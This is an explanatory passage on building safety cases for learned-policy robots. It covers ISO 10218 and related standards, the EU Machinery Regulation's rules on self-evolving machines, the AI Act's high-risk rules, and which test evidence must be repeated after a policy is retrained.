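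A closed container or a lower temperature would reduce the harm if the policy tips the soup. A locked cabinet could release only the medicine packet that matches the patient's barcode, so that the policy no longer chooses the packet, and a nurse could check it again.

A safety case is harder to make for a household robot that accepts any instruction, because whether an instruction is harmful can depend on what its words mean in that room. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) examines instructions that only imply a harm, and *HazardArena* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of semantic safety. No set of test instructions covers everything a person might ask for, so a safety case is much easier to defend for a robot with a short list of permitted tasks.

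### The rules in October 2026

The current edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. Part 1 covers a robot's design, risk reduction and information for users (ISO, 2025). Under Part 1, the robot counts as an incomplete machine, so someone also has to assess the finished cell with its gripper and parts. Part 1 doesn't apply where the public has access. Its published scope doesn't mention learned behaviour, so a robot run by a learned policy isn't exempt from the general requirements. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity, and the certification company SGS included secure software updates when it assessed one maker's robots against the standard.

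ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover AI in functional safety, but it is still in development. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. For now, engineers have TR 5469, which describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements for certification.

ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft. Its scope excludes homes and other non-industrial places and doesn't mention whether the robots learned to balance. ZDNet Korea reports that Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028.

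The Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
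- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

Under the machinery regulation, an independent body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises. For all machines, the regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if they could create a hazard.

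The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that engineers train once and then freeze. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it also covers behaviour learned before delivery, but this is one firm's reading. A manufacturer that uses a frozen network to detect people should settle the question with an assessment body before assuming that the term excludes it.

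Under a further change that took effect on 27 July 2026, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has to add them to the regulation by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

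A Northern Ireland government memorandum, the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), explains which machines the high-risk rules cover. The AI must either protect people or be able to endanger them if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the law provides independent assessment. AI that only automates work or improves performance doesn't count. The UK government expects relatively few products to meet both conditions at present. A bracket arm with a conventional scanner may well fall outside the high-risk rules, but its manufacturer still has to assess all its hazards.

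### What survives a new version of the policy

Suppose the factory retrains the policy because it often drops small brackets. The new version may drop fewer of them and also sort cracked brackets differently. The safety case therefore has to show which evidence depends on the policy:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| List of hazards | Still useful, but the team must review it, especially if the arm has new tasks or parts |
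| Certificate and stopping time of the protective layer | Valid if the hardware, settings, load and layout stay the same and the layer takes no input from the policy |
| Sorting and drop trials | Repeat; the test scenes and scoring rules can stay |
| Perturbation tests | Repeat, including every scene in which an earlier version failed |
| Probes, named features and steering results | Repeat; the same direction in the activations may have a different meaning |
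| Thresholds of the runtime monitor | Calibrate again with new successful runs; a monitor that reads activations may also need retraining |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat, because the weights have changed |
| Audit of the training data | Check the new recordings and how they combine with the old ones |

Trials of different policy versions can't be pooled. If version 3 made no mistakes in 300 trials and version 4 makes none in another 300, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on version 4's error rate is still about 1 percent. Keeping the policy outside the safety function therefore has a second advantage, because the evidence for the safety function, which is the most expensive to produce, remains valid when the policy is updated.

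Under the Machinery Regulation, an update is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls. Retraining that the manufacturer planned doesn't meet this definition. If a customer retrains the arm to handle glass and has to add such a guard, the update probably is a substantial modification.

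The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. A policy outside the safety function may not count as safety software, but the factory should log its versions anyway, because otherwise nobody can tell which test results apply to the policy on the robot. The same problem arises when a company runs a policy through a vendor's hosted service, as Physical Intelligence's customers can. The vendor has to keep each version fixed and announce changes in advance, so the customer can repeat the tests before the new version controls the robot.
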